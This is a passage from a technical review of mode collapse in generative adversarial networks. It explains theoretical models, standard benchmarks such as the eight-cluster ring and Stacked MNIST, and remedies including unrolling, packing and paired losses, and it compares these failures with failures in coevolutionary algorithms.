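Looking ahead brings the generator closer to facing the best possible discriminator, so it is worth knowing whether the best possible discriminator would be enough. Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, settled this for a model simple enough to analyse completely. The real data are single numbers, half of them from one bell curve and half from another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The generator has the same form, and training adjusts only its two means. The discriminator is a pair of intervals on the number line. It scores a number 1 inside them and 0 outside, and it moves their ends to raise

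$$L = P_{\text{data}}(\text{inside}) + 1 - P_{g}(\text{inside})$$

The best intervals cover exactly the stretches where real data are denser than generated data. Two intervals are enough because the difference between two such densities crosses zero at most three times.

Li and colleagues proved that if the discriminator jumps to its best intervals before each generator step, training converges from almost any start. The true means must lie within a fixed range and at least a distance δ apart, and so must the generator's starting means. After training, the probabilities that the generator and the true distribution assign to any set of numbers differ by at most δ. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially as δ shrinks. The proof shows that, away from the solution, the loss is steep enough for each step to make progress, and that two means that start apart never merge.

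They then simulated training in which the discriminator takes gradient steps instead. The true means were −0.5 and 0.5, and each of the generator's two starting means ranged over a grid from −1 to 1. For each point on the grid, they ran training 120 times for 3,000 steps, starting from random discriminator intervals, and counted a run as a success if the final distance was below 0.1. They repeated the experiment once with the best discriminator at every step and once with unrolling by five steps.

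All three methods failed when the two starting means were equal, because equal means receive equal gradients and can never separate. From every other starting point, the optimal discriminator always succeeded, while ordinary gradient steps often failed and unrolling failed less often, but still frequently. In individual runs, Li and colleagues saw the generator oscillate wildly before its two means merged, and also saw it stop at the wrong values because its gradient had vanished.

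One cause was a process called discriminator collapse. If an interval lies entirely where generated data are denser than real data, every part of it lowers *L*. Gradient steps therefore pull its ends together until it has no width. An interval of zero width contributes nothing to the generator's gradient and never widens again.

In their example, the true means are −2 and 2, the generator's are −1 and 2.5, and one discriminator interval runs from −1 to 0.2. Generated data are denser than real data throughout this interval. At 0, for example, the generated density is about 0.130 and the real density about 0.054. The best discriminator would cover everything below about −1.5. To reach that region by small steps, the interval would first have to cover more of the stretch between −1.5 and −1, which would lower *L*, so it shrinks instead. More discriminator steps only complete the collapse.

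Losing one interval can make the generator's two means merge. Suppose the true means are −0.5 and 0.5, and the only remaining interval covers 0.2 to 0.8. Each of the generator's bell curves puts the most probability inside that interval when it is centred on 0.5, so both means move there if the interval stays still long enough. Generated data are then denser than real data everywhere above 0, so the remaining interval also shrinks to nothing and the generator stays collapsed, with no gradient.

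The model has limits as a picture of mode collapse. Two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means are 1 apart blend into a single hump, so the failures in the main simulation are merged components, not visibly missing clusters. Real discriminators are networks with many parameters, and it isn't obvious that part of one can shut down so completely. When Li and colleagues changed the loss by putting an absolute value around *L*, training succeeded more often but still frequently failed, and intervals still collapsed. The model is simple enough that researchers have rerun it with evolving populations in place of gradient steps.

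### Shared weights

In Li and colleagues' model, the generator's two means can move separately, but any change to a neural network's weights moves all of its outputs at once. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Durr, Mroueh and colleagues, 2022) studied the consequences by replacing the generator with a cloud of particles, each representing the generator's output for one fixed list of random numbers.

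How strongly two outputs move together depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a change of weights that moves one output also moves another. In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, and long random lists are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these conditions the kernel takes roughly two values, *g*₁ for an output paired with itself and *g*₂ for any two different outputs. With *N* particles, the particle at *X*<sub>a</sub> then moves as follows:

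$$\frac{dX_a}{dt} = \alpha\left[\frac{g_1 - g_2}{N}\,\nabla D(X_a) + g_2\,\langle \nabla D\rangle\right]$$

Here α is the generator's learning rate, ∇*D*(*X*<sub>a</sub>) is the slope of the discriminator's score at the particle's own position, and the angle brackets denote the average over all particles. The first term moves each particle in the direction that locally raises its score, while the second gives every particle the same push.

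Durr and colleagues tested the model on eight tight clusters arranged in a circle of radius 2, with 2,000 particles starting in a cloud at the centre. When the coupling ratio *g*₂/*g*₁ was 0, the cloud had split by step 100 and soon covered all eight clusters. When the ratio was 1/5, the cloud stayed together and moved to one cluster, the discriminator lowered its score for that cluster, and the cloud moved to another, apparently without end. Both runs started from the same cloud, so the coupling caused the different outcomes.

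Even a ratio of 1/5 makes the shared push strong, because the factor 1/*N* applies only to the local term. With 2,000 particles, the coefficient of the shared push is 500 times that of the local term. The cloud can split only if the slopes on its different sides almost cancel.

This puts a heavy demand on the discriminator. Suppose particles are spread evenly from −1 to 1 on a line, and the discriminator's score has a V-shaped minimum at *b*, with slope −*s* to its left and *s* to its right. The average slope is then −*sb*. Particles on the two sides move apart only if the local term outweighs the shared one, which requires

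$$|b| < \frac{g_1 - g_2}{N g_2}$$

With a ratio of 1/5 and 2,000 particles, the minimum must be within 0.002 of the cloud's centre, or the particles all slide away in the same direction, including those on the far slope.

Neural networks tend to learn coarse features before fine ones, so a discriminator needs time to place its minimum so precisely. Durr and colleagues therefore expected extra discriminator steps to offset stronger coupling. They varied the number of steps and the coupling ratio over many runs of 5,000 iterations, using 200 particles and a discriminator with one hidden layer. A clear boundary separated collapse from coverage, and the number of discriminator steps needed to avoid collapse rose as a power of the coupling ratio. With a different type of unit in the discriminator, the relationship was exponential, which matches how slowly such networks are thought to learn fine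 detail. Raising the discriminator's learning rate had a similar effect to adding steps. Particles settled precisely on the eight clusters only well beyond the boundary.

Damping also helped, as it does for the Dirac-GAN. At a ratio of 1/5, the cloud had moved from cluster to cluster, but a penalty on the gradients that drive the generator made it spread evenly over all eight. The penalty worked best at intermediate strengths.

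The model relies on strong assumptions. The generator is infinitely wide, its kernel stays fixed and has only two values, and training reuses one batch of random inputs, whereas real training draws new ones at every step. The model also equates mode collapse with continual movement between modes, so it does little to explain a generator that settles on three digits and keeps producing only those.

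Sharing weights spreads a preference for one mode, but something else has to create that preference. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, make this point with a more general formula, which allows the kernel to change during training but assumes an optimal discriminator. Each generated sample contributes a correction that pulls outputs towards regions where real data are common and pushes them away from regions where generated data already are. The kernel then passes that correction on to the outputs for other random inputs. If a few inputs dominate, many outputs move the same way. Guo and colleagues state that this does not explain why the preference arises, and they suggest that it originates with the discriminator, for example from vanishing gradients or weak penalties for missing modes.

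Mode collapse can also occur without coupling. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) considers generators whose outputs can move freely, and gives a toy example in which a discriminator with a kink in its score shrinks all the generator's outputs to a single point. Samples on either side of a sharp peak climb towards it at full speed and meet there, whereas near a smooth peak they slow down as the slope flattens. The paper conjectures that collapse may occur where the discriminator's gradient jumps, but how it happens in practice remains a mystery, according to the same paper.

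Shared weights distinguish GANs from coevolution. When an evolutionary algorithm alters one individual, the others stay the same, which corresponds to a coupling ratio of 0. Populations can still lose variety, but through selection, as copies of the winners replace the losers.

### A discriminator with limited capacity

In all these models, collapse is a failure to reach equilibrium. But Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can lack variety even when the game is essentially at equilibrium and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

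Their argument begins with *m* pictures drawn at random from the real distribution and a generator that produces only those, each equally often. Any one discriminator gives this collection nearly the same average score as it gives the full distribution, for the same reason that an opinion poll comes close to the result for a whole population. The typical error is proportional to 1/√*m*. A discriminator trained against this particular generator might still find some difference, so the result has to hold for every possible discriminator at once. But a network with *p* parameters can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms, and the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to *p*. It follows that a collection of size

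$$m \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to keep every discriminator of that size from separating the two average scores by more than ε. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't change this, since its size is what limits it.

The collection can still be large. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, *p*/ε² is 100 million pictures. A random collection of that size would contain about ten million of each digit, so this theorem cannot explain why a generator makes only 1s, 7s and 9s. It does show that a generator can fool the discriminator without producing the full variety of pictures, and that it can leave out rare kinds of picture without penalty.

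Arora and colleagues also asked whether the game has an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none in which each player always makes the same move, and they note that small GANs with the same problem are easy to construct. They proved that, for any real distribution, a mixture of roughly *p*/ε² generators can prevent every discriminator of size *p* from doing more than ε better than random guessing. They then showed how to combine the mixture into one larger network whose parameter count grows as *p*². An approximate equilibrium therefore exists for a large enough generator, but the proof does not show that training will find it.

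In practice, Arora and colleagues trained mixtures of up to five generators and five discriminators. They tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using the Inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied pictures. A mixture scored 7.72, against 7.16 for a single pair and 7.34 for a single pair five times as large. They adjusted each generator's share of the output with a rule from the multiplicative-weights family. Some shares dwindled during training, as strategies do in evolutionary models, and they had to add a term to the loss to keep the shares even.

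Bai and colleagues later argued that even with limited capacity, a discriminator suitably matched to its generator can detect a lack of diversity without an enormous amount of data.

### Bad local minima

Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that the generator's loss has no local minima other than the global minimum if the discriminator has unlimited capacity and is always optimal for the current generator. The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. A generator that makes too many 7s and no 4s could then gradually lower the probability of a 7 and raise that of a 4. But training changes the distribution by moving samples. To turn a 7 into a 4, the generator has to pass through images that are neither, and an ideal discriminator classifies all of those as fake.

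Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, analysed the loss from this point of view. In their smallest case there are two real points, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two generated points that can move anywhere. They compared the original loss, divided by two, with a paired loss of the kind that R3GAN uses, which scores each generated point against a real one. For the best possible discriminator, the values are:

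| Position of the two generated points | Original loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| one on *x*₁, the other on neither | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| both on *x*₁ | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| one on *x*₁, one on *x*₂ | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The generator is trained to minimize the value, which is lowest in the last row. If both points start at *x*₁, one of them has to move to *x*₂ to reach that minimum. Under the original loss, the value rises from −0.48 to −0.35 as soon as the point leaves *x*₁ and doesn't fall to −0.69 until it reaches *x*₂. The collapsed position is therefore a strict local minimum. Under the paired loss, the value stays at −0.35 until the point reaches *x*₂, then falls.

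In the collapsed row, *x*₁ has one real point and two generated ones, so the best discriminator scores *x*₁ as ⅓ and *x*₂ as 1. The original loss is then ¼(log ⅓ + log 1 + 2 log ⅔), or −0.48. The paired loss compares each generated point with its own real partner. The points in one pair coincide, so no discriminator can tell them apart, and the pair contributes log ½. The other pair is perfectly separable and contributes zero, wherever its generated point is.

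Sun and colleagues proved that with *n* real points and *n* generated ones, the original loss has *n*<sup>n</sup> − *n*! such minima, and that in each of them several generated points share one real point. For *n* = 10, there are almost 10 billion of these minima, compared with about 3.6 million arrangements that match the data. The result also holds for two other common losses, hinge and least squares. For the paired loss, they proved that every arrangement has a path to a correct one along which the loss never rises. They left the Wasserstein loss as an open problem.

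The existence of a path doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will follow it, and a local minimum may be easy to escape when the discriminator isn't perfect. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for these minima in real training, on two clusters of points around 0 and 4. With the original loss, the generated points gathered around 0, and the discriminator's loss fell to about 0.48. At iteration 2,800, the discriminator gave the point 0 a score of about ⅓ and the point 4 a score of about 1. All three values match the analysis. The generator eventually escaped, but with the paired loss it escaped roughly three times as fast, in 800 iterations. Wider networks shortened the delay for both losses. When one cluster was much larger than the other, training with the original loss ended in collapse, while the paired loss produced both clusters in about the right proportions.

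### Whether the explanations compete

The explanations make different assumptions about the discriminator, and so they disagree about whether training it harder would prevent collapse.

| Explanation | Assumed discriminator | Effect of more discriminator training |
|---|---|---|
| Order of play | fixed while the generator moves | helps |
| Discriminator collapse | moves by small gradient steps | helps only if the steps approach the best discriminator |
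| Shared weights | learns coarse features before fine ones | helps, and stronger coupling needs more |
| Limited capacity | already the best of its size | no effect |
| Bad local minima | already the best possible | no effect, but a paired loss helps |

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A slow discriminator leaves one point with the highest score, the generator's shared weights move all the generated samples toward that point, and a local minimum may then keep them there. Limited capacity is different because it concerns the modes that are still missing after training has gone well.

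The clearest conflict is between two theorems about a perfect discriminator. Li and colleagues proved that one prevents collapse when the data come from bell curves, while Sun and colleagues proved that collapse is a local minimum even with one when the data are isolated points. Bell curves overlap everywhere, so an optimal discriminator always gives the generator a slope to follow towards the part it is missing. Isolated points don't overlap, so moving a generated point brings no improvement until it lands exactly on a real one. Photographs are probably closer to isolated points, since they fill so little of the space of possible images. Li and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Arjovsky and Bottou suggesting that an optimal discriminator can be undesirable in some settings. Li and colleagues' theorem is therefore weak grounds for expecting a stronger discriminator to cure collapse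 in image generators. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that running several discriminator steps per generator step does not usually bring a clear improvement.

Local minima are also a separate problem from the circling described in the last section. Sun and colleagues point out that training can circle around a good solution or a bad one. Results from Huang and colleagues support the distinction. In their 1,000-mode test, after R1 and R2 had stabilised training, the generator trained with the original loss still covered only 693 modes, while the one trained with the paired loss covered all 1,000. The analysis would predict this result, but the comparison doesn't prove that local minima were responsible, because the discriminator in a real run is never optimal.

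Models that can be solved exactly also favour the view that there are several kinds of failure. The single-layer model that can either oscillate or collapse, depending on its settings, comes from *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN* (2018), which also shows that adding noise can stabilise training. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs*, extended this line of work to data with several correlated features. Their generator is linear, and its task is to find the few directions in which the data vary by more than noise. When the noise level η is the same in real and generated data, a direction of strength λ can be learned stably only if

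$$\tau\eta^2 < \lambda < \frac{2\tau^2\eta^2}{\tilde{\tau}}$$

where τ is the discriminator's learning rate and τ̃ the generator's. Weaker directions never emerge from the noise, and stronger ones make the correct solution unstable.

In one simulation, the strengths were 1 and 10.8, with τ = 0.5 and η = 1. These settings give a lower limit of 0.5, which both strengths exceed. The upper limit is 0.5/τ̃, so the stronger direction stays below it only if the generator learning rate is below about 0.046, and training began to diverge near that value. Correlations between features can help, since several weak features that vary together may form one direction strong enough to learn, but if the correlation is too strong, the combined direction exceeds the upper limit.

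According to the formula, training the discriminator harder has a drawback. Raising τ widens the interval but also raises its lower limit, so the weakest features drop out. Losing these features is not the same as missing a cluster, and a linear generator is much simpler than a deep network, but in this model a setting that prevents one kind of failure can cause another.

Generative models can also lose modes without adversarial training. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses a small network that learns to remove noise from data, with no discriminator, and finds that something close to mode collapse can still reduce the variety of its output. This effect can worsen if the network then trains on its own output. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) reports collapse in continuous normalising flows,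 which also have no discriminator and carry random points to the data along learned paths. The cause is a stable solution in which the weights act in only a few directions, so separate groups of starting points end up together.

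## Controlled tests of mode collapse on small datasets

Nobody knows how many modes a collection of photographs has, so researchers cannot count the ones a generator misses. They therefore test remedies for mode collapse on small artificial datasets with a known number of modes. Two of these tests have become standard.

### The ring and Stacked MNIST

The ring test uses points in a plane, grouped in eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) used a circle of radius 1 and clusters with a standard deviation of 0.01. This puts neighbouring centres about 77 standard deviations apart, so the clusters are nearly isolated points. After training, they drew 2,500 points from the generator and counted a cluster as covered if at least one point fell within three standard deviations of its centre. They also recorded the share of points that fell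 that close to any centre, which is 98.9% for real data. A companion test uses 25 clusters in a square grid.

The Stacked MNIST test uses images built from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each stacked image combines three of these pictures, chosen at random, as its red, green and blue channels. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally common digit combinations, each counted as one mode. A classifier already trained on MNIST identifies the digit in each channel of about 26,000 generated images, and the score is the number of combinations that appear at least once. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times, so it would almost never miss one by chance.

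A second score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how evenly the generator spreads its output. If *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share of generated images that show combination *i*, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i q_i \log(1000\,q_i)$$

The score is 0 when all combinations are equally common and 6.9 when the generator makes only one. A generator that makes *m* combinations equally often scores log(1000/*m*), so dropping half of them raises the score by only 0.69.

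*Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the test that put the three digits side by side and made some digits rarer than others. DCGAN, a common image GAN of the time, missed between 89 and 205 of the 1,000 combinations.

### Unrolled GANs

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, used both tests to study unrolling, which includes the discriminator's coming updates in the generator's gradient. Each generator update works as follows:

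1. Copy the discriminator and run *k* training updates on the copy, with the generator fixed.
2. Score the generated samples with the updated copy.
3. Compute how a change in the generator's weights would alter those scores, including the effect it would have on the copy's *k* updates.
4. Update the generator, discard the copy, and give the real discriminator one ordinary update.

The third step distinguishes unrolling from simply training the discriminator more. If the generator shifts more of its output to 7s, the copy's updates will lower the score of 7s, and the generator's gradient accounts for that drop in advance. With only extra discriminator steps, the generator would still treat the discriminator as fixed. The term this adds to the gradient disappears if the copy trains to its optimum, because small changes to its weights then no longer affect the loss. Unrolling therefore helps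 when the discriminator is still some way from its best response, as it usually is in practice.

The ordinary GAN produced only one of the ring's eight clusters at a time. With ten unrolling steps, the generator soon covered all eight and kept covering them.

The results on Stacked MNIST were less clear-cut. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably sized networks covered all 1,000 combinations even without unrolling, contrary to what Che and colleagues had reported, so they had to shrink the networks to make the test difficult. Ten unrolling steps then raised the average number of combinations covered from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the generator's size. They explain that unrolling in effect gives a weak discriminator more capacity. It also increases the computation needed for each training step in proportion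 to the number of unrolling steps.

A low count on Stacked MNIST may therefore reflect small networks or an unbalanced training schedule more than a weakness of GANs in general. In one widely copied set-up, the generator gets two updates for each discriminator update. Lin and colleagues trained a DCGAN this way, and it covered only 79 combinations. On the ring, their ordinary GAN covered an average of 6.3 of the eight clusters, while the one Metz and colleagues trained covered only one at a time.

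### Discriminators that receive several samples at once

Another remedy changes the discriminator's input. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, pointed out that a discriminator that scores images one at a time gives the generator no signal to make them less alike. Similar images get similar gradients, so they move together, and once they coincide they can't separate.

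Minibatch discrimination lets the discriminator measure how similar the images in a batch are. For each image, a layer of the discriminator computes a list of features and the distance *d* between that list and every other image's list. It converts each distance to *e*<sup>−d</sup>, which is 1 for identical features and nearly 0 for very different ones, and adds up the results. In a batch of 100 identical images, each image's total is 99. The discriminator still scores each image separately, but it can now treat a high total as a sign that the image is fake, and the generator can lower the total by producing more varied images.

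Lin and colleagues proposed a simpler version, called packing, which changes only the discriminator's input layer. The discriminator receives two or more samples together, all real or all generated, and gives the whole group one score.

Packing penalises missing modes more than other errors. For example, one generator of handwritten digits might drop two digits and make the other eight equally often, while another makes all ten but gives five of them a share of 14% each and the other five 6% each. The best possible discriminator that sees one digit at a time classifies 60% of samples correctly against either generator. With pairs, it reaches 68% against the generator that drops digits and only 62% against the uneven one, because a real pair often includes a digit that the first generator never makes, which shows that the pair is real. Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

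With two samples packed together, the DCGAN covered all 1,000 combinations in each of ten runs, up from 79 without packing. Repeat tests used small discriminators and added minibatch discrimination. The table gives the average number of combinations covered. The figures for the ordinary and unrolled GANs come from Metz and colleagues.

| Method | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
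|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 31 | 628 |
| Unrolled, 1 step | 65 | 524 |
| Unrolled, 5 steps | 236 | 732 |
| Unrolled, 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| Packing, 2 samples | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, 4 samples | 667 | 820 |

Packing has a clear advantage only with the smaller discriminator. In the right-hand column, the best methods differ by at most about 25 combinations, and many of the standard errors are larger than that. The baseline also varies depending on who runs it. When Lin and colleagues reran the ordinary GAN, it covered 79 and 488 combinations instead of 31 and 628.

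Minibatch discrimination was especially inconsistent. With the same networks, it covered 24 of the 25 clusters on the grid but only 4 of the 8 on the ring. In the set-up where packing covered all 1,000 combinations, minibatch discrimination covered only 25, fewer than the plain DCGAN. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may have too many parameters, since it increased the discriminator's parameter count from 4.3 million to 48 million.

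### Scoring each generated sample against a real one

The paired loss used in R3GAN needs neither unrolling nor batch statistics. Huang and colleagues compared it with the original loss on Stacked MNIST, which has 1,000 modes, using a small network and both gradient penalties. The generator trained with the original loss covered 693 modes and had a KL divergence of 0.927, while the one trained with the paired loss covered all 1,000 and had a divergence of 0.078. If the first generator had produced its 693 modes equally often, its divergence would have been 0.37, so it also produced some of them far more often than others.

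We can see why pairing discourages dropped modes from an example in which the data are half 1s and half 7s and the generator makes only 1s. The scores below are the discriminator's outputs before the logistic function converts them to probabilities.

1. No generated picture looks like a 7, so the discriminator can raise the score of 7s without also raising the score of any fakes. Suppose that real 7s score 6, and that a generator update has just brought the generated 1s up to 3, level with real 1s.
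2. Under the original loss, in the form that people use in practice, training pushes each generated picture towards a higher score with a strength of 1 − *D*. A score of 3 means that *D* is about 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. The score of the 7s does not enter the calculation.
3. The discriminator then lowers the score of the generated 1s, the generator adjusts them slightly to bring the score back up, and this can continue without the generator ever making a 7.
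4. Under the paired loss, the push depends on how far a generated picture scores below the real picture paired with it. When a generated 1 is next to a real 1, the difference is 0 and the push is 0.5. Next to a real 7, the difference is 3 and the push is 0.95.
5. The generated 1s therefore remain under strong pressure for as long as some real pictures outscore them. Once the generator makes 7s as often as they occur in the data, the discriminator has no reason to favour 7s, and the scores can level out.

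The push follows the slope of the discriminator's score at the generated picture's position, so it leads to the 7s only if scores rise along the way. Pairing helps here too, because it removes the local minimum that would trap the surplus 1s. Together, R1 and R2 act roughly like noise added to both the real and generated pictures, which smooths the scores.

How much pairing helps depends on the networks. Sun and colleagues compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower is better. With a plain network, the paired loss scored 33.8 and the original loss 49.1. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, reduced this gap to less than one point. With a different type of network that had a quarter of the usual channels,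 the gap was 14 points even with spectral normalisation. This matches their prediction that wide networks escape bad local minima more easily.

The full R3GAN network covered all 1,000 combinations with a KL divergence of 0.029. A perfect generator would score about 0.02 on 26,000 images through chance alone, so this test leaves little room for improvement. Huang and colleagues list StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN from 2020, at 940 combinations and 0.42. They also list packing at 992 combinations and 0.28, although Lin and colleagues reported 1,000 and 0.06 for it. Comparisons between rows are therefore less reliable than comparing the two losses on the same small network.

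### Collapse within modes

A generator can cover every combination and still be very uneven, because a combination that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times. In the table from Huang and colleagues, one method covered all 1,000 combinations but had a KL divergence of 1.49, worse than the 0.927 of the GAN that covered only 693. Neither score measures variety within a combination, so a generator that drew every 7 identically could still get a perfect score on both.

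Metz and colleagues tested for this in 2016 using images of single digits, each coloured at random from a bell curve. They compared the colours in the generated images with those in the data. With their largest networks, ten unrolling steps reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two colour distributions from 0.034 to 0.025, though a single step increased it to 0.050. The missing colours were almost impossible to notice by eye.

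Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, studied "many-to-one collapse", in which very different lists of random numbers produce nearly the same output. They used two easily confused measures, recall and coverage. Recall is the share of real samples that fall within a neighbourhood around some generated sample. Coverage draws the neighbourhoods around the real samples instead and counts how many contain a generated one. Scattered generated samples have large neighbourhoods, so a few of them can produce high recall even when most of the output is bunched together.

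They trained GANs on points spread evenly around a continuous circle, which has no separate modes to drop. The ordinary GAN had a recall of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.34. Adding R1 raised recall to 0.95 but coverage only to 0.37, because most generated points still lay on a few short arcs. R3GAN's paired loss did not prevent the bunching in their two-dimensional tests either, though they showed this only in plots.

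Their remedy has a similar name to the paired loss but works differently. A third network predicts which list of random numbers produced each sample, and the generator is penalised when the prediction is wrong. If two lists produce the same picture, the third network can't distinguish them, so the penalty encourages distinct outputs. On the circle, the penalty raised coverage to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, it raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 and left recall unchanged. With data augmentation, which shows the discriminator altered copies of the images, coverage was already 0.780 and the penalty raised it only to 0.784.

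Lin, Huang and Liu conclude that augmentation hides many-to-one collapse without resolving it. The figures also fit a simpler reading, that augmentation removes most of the problem for images. Mapping two random inputs to the same output also does no harm if the outputs as a whole match the data. In 2017, Lin and colleagues had already noted that a generator's reuse of outputs and its missing of modes can each occur without the other, and they chose to judge a generator only by the distribution of its samples.

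### Mode collapse in current image and video models

Large GANs can now be trained without collapsing to a few images, but many one-step and few-step generators, including some trained without a discriminator, still produce less variety than slower models.

*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) describes the largest recent test of R3GAN's recipe, a transformer-based GAN called GAT. It uses the paired loss and approximations of R1 and R2 that need little computation. The main obstacles to making GAT larger were unstable training and early generator layers that contributed almost nothing. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to the network's width stabilized training, and extra training signals for the intermediate layers addressed the second problem. GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, a record at the time for generating an image in one step.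 *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reached 1.29 with a different kind of model.

A generator can have a low FID and still lack variety. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) argue that a generator producing a few sharp, nearly identical images per class can get a better FID than one that also covers rare images. On CIFAR-10, they measured almost the same FID for StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, and EDM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise in many steps, but recall was 0.47 for the GAN and 0.62 for the diffusion model. Low recall also occurs without adversarial training, though they call mode collapse the central concern with that method. In their table, a consistency model, which generates an image in one step and was trained without a discriminator, had a recall of 0.42. Huang and colleagues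 report a recall of 0.57 for R3GAN on the same dataset, much closer to the diffusion model's.

Most adversarial training of large image models now happens in distillation, where a fast "student" model learns to generate in a few steps what a slow diffusion model, the "teacher", generates in many. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much variety the students keep. Its main measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* images for a prompt meets the prompt's requirements. If each image for a prompt succeeds with probability *q*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>k</sup>, which is then averaged over prompts.

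A narrow model is easier to detect with this measure as *k* grows. With one image per prompt, a model that always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest scores 0.5, while a model that succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt scores 0.3. With eight images, the first model still scores 0.5, but the second reaches 0.94.

Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using *k* images per prompt, with *k* up to 256. Where the benchmark gave graded scores, they used the best score among the *k* images. Every student led when each model made one image, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as *k* increased. For one pair of models, on three prompts that both always got right, the teacher's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

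Some of these students were trained partly with a discriminator, but it did not necessarily cause the loss of variety. In a controlled comparison of students distilled from the same teacher, Wang and colleagues traced the loss to the distillation objective. DMD2, which matches the student's overall distribution to the teacher's and adds an adversarial term, lost variety during training. A method that trains the student to follow the teacher's path from noise to image kept it. The only student that stayed ahead of its teacher on all four benchmarks was also trained to follow its teacher's path.

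*Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) reports a substantial drop in variety for video models trained with DMD2 and its predecessor, DMD, and attributes it to the KL divergence that both minimise. This divergence has the same form as the one in Stacked MNIST, with the teacher's distribution in place of the 1,000 equal combinations. If a student drops half of the teacher's equally common modes, the divergence is only 0.69, but it can grow without limit if the student makes something the teacher never makes, so dropping modes is the safer error. *Uncertainty DMD* (2026) also diagnoses mode collapse in fast video models that generate a clip piece by piece, by making several videos from one prompt and measuring how widely their features spread.

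In image generation, some researchers even add an adversarial objective to DMD to reduce its mode collapse, according to *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026).

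## Experiments that compare evolving populations with adversarially trained networks

Most of the remedies tested so far came from researchers who train neural networks. In 2018, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed borrowing some from evolutionary computation. Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, wrote that evolutionary researchers had identified most of the failures of GAN training decades earlier, and they paired three failures from each field:

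| Failure in coevolution | Failure in GANs |
|---|---|
| Focusing | Mode collapse |
| Relativism | Discriminator collapse |
| Loss of gradient | Vanishing gradients |

They match the pairs in a single sentence, without argument, so the pairs have to be judged by their definitions.

### How well the three pairs fit

Focusing fits mode collapse well if we treat the generator as one individual and each digit it can draw as one of its abilities. A generator that makes only 1s, 7s and 9s resembles the tennis player who only hits hard, because it has lost the seven abilities that its current opponent doesn't test. But this comparison covers only collapse caused by a slow discriminator. A generator's shared weights can also pull all its outputs towards one mode, and a bad local minimum can keep them there even when the best possible discriminator penalises the missing modes. Focusing resembles neither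 of these, because in the numbers game neglecting an ability doesn't lower an individual's score until a new opponent appears.

Relativism is a poor match for discriminator collapse. Relativism is a fault in scoring, because scores depend on the current opponents, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues themselves describe discriminator collapse as a discriminator stuck in a local minimum, which is a fault in the search. Discriminator collapse mainly leaves the generator without any direction, which is closer to loss of gradient.

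The generator's loss is a better counterpart to relativism, because it can rise either when the pictures get worse or when the discriminator gets better. *COEGAN* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that evolves the layout of generators and discriminators while gradient descent trains their weights. The loss of the best generator tended to rise over the generations even though its pictures improved. The researchers concluded that the loss was useless for deciding which generators to keep, and used FID, which compares generated pictures directly with real ones.

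Loss of gradient and vanishing gradients have the same cause: one side wins so thoroughly that the other learns nothing from losing. Vanishing gradients, however, can occur after a less complete win. If a discriminator gives one generator's pictures a score of 0.001 and another's 0.002, the slopes under the original loss are about as small as the scores, so gradient descent barely changes either generator. A selection rule that ranks generators by score still favors the second one just as strongly as if the gap were large, and fails only when the scores are equal. Without guidance from selection, a population drifts through mutation, while a generator without a gradient stays where it is.

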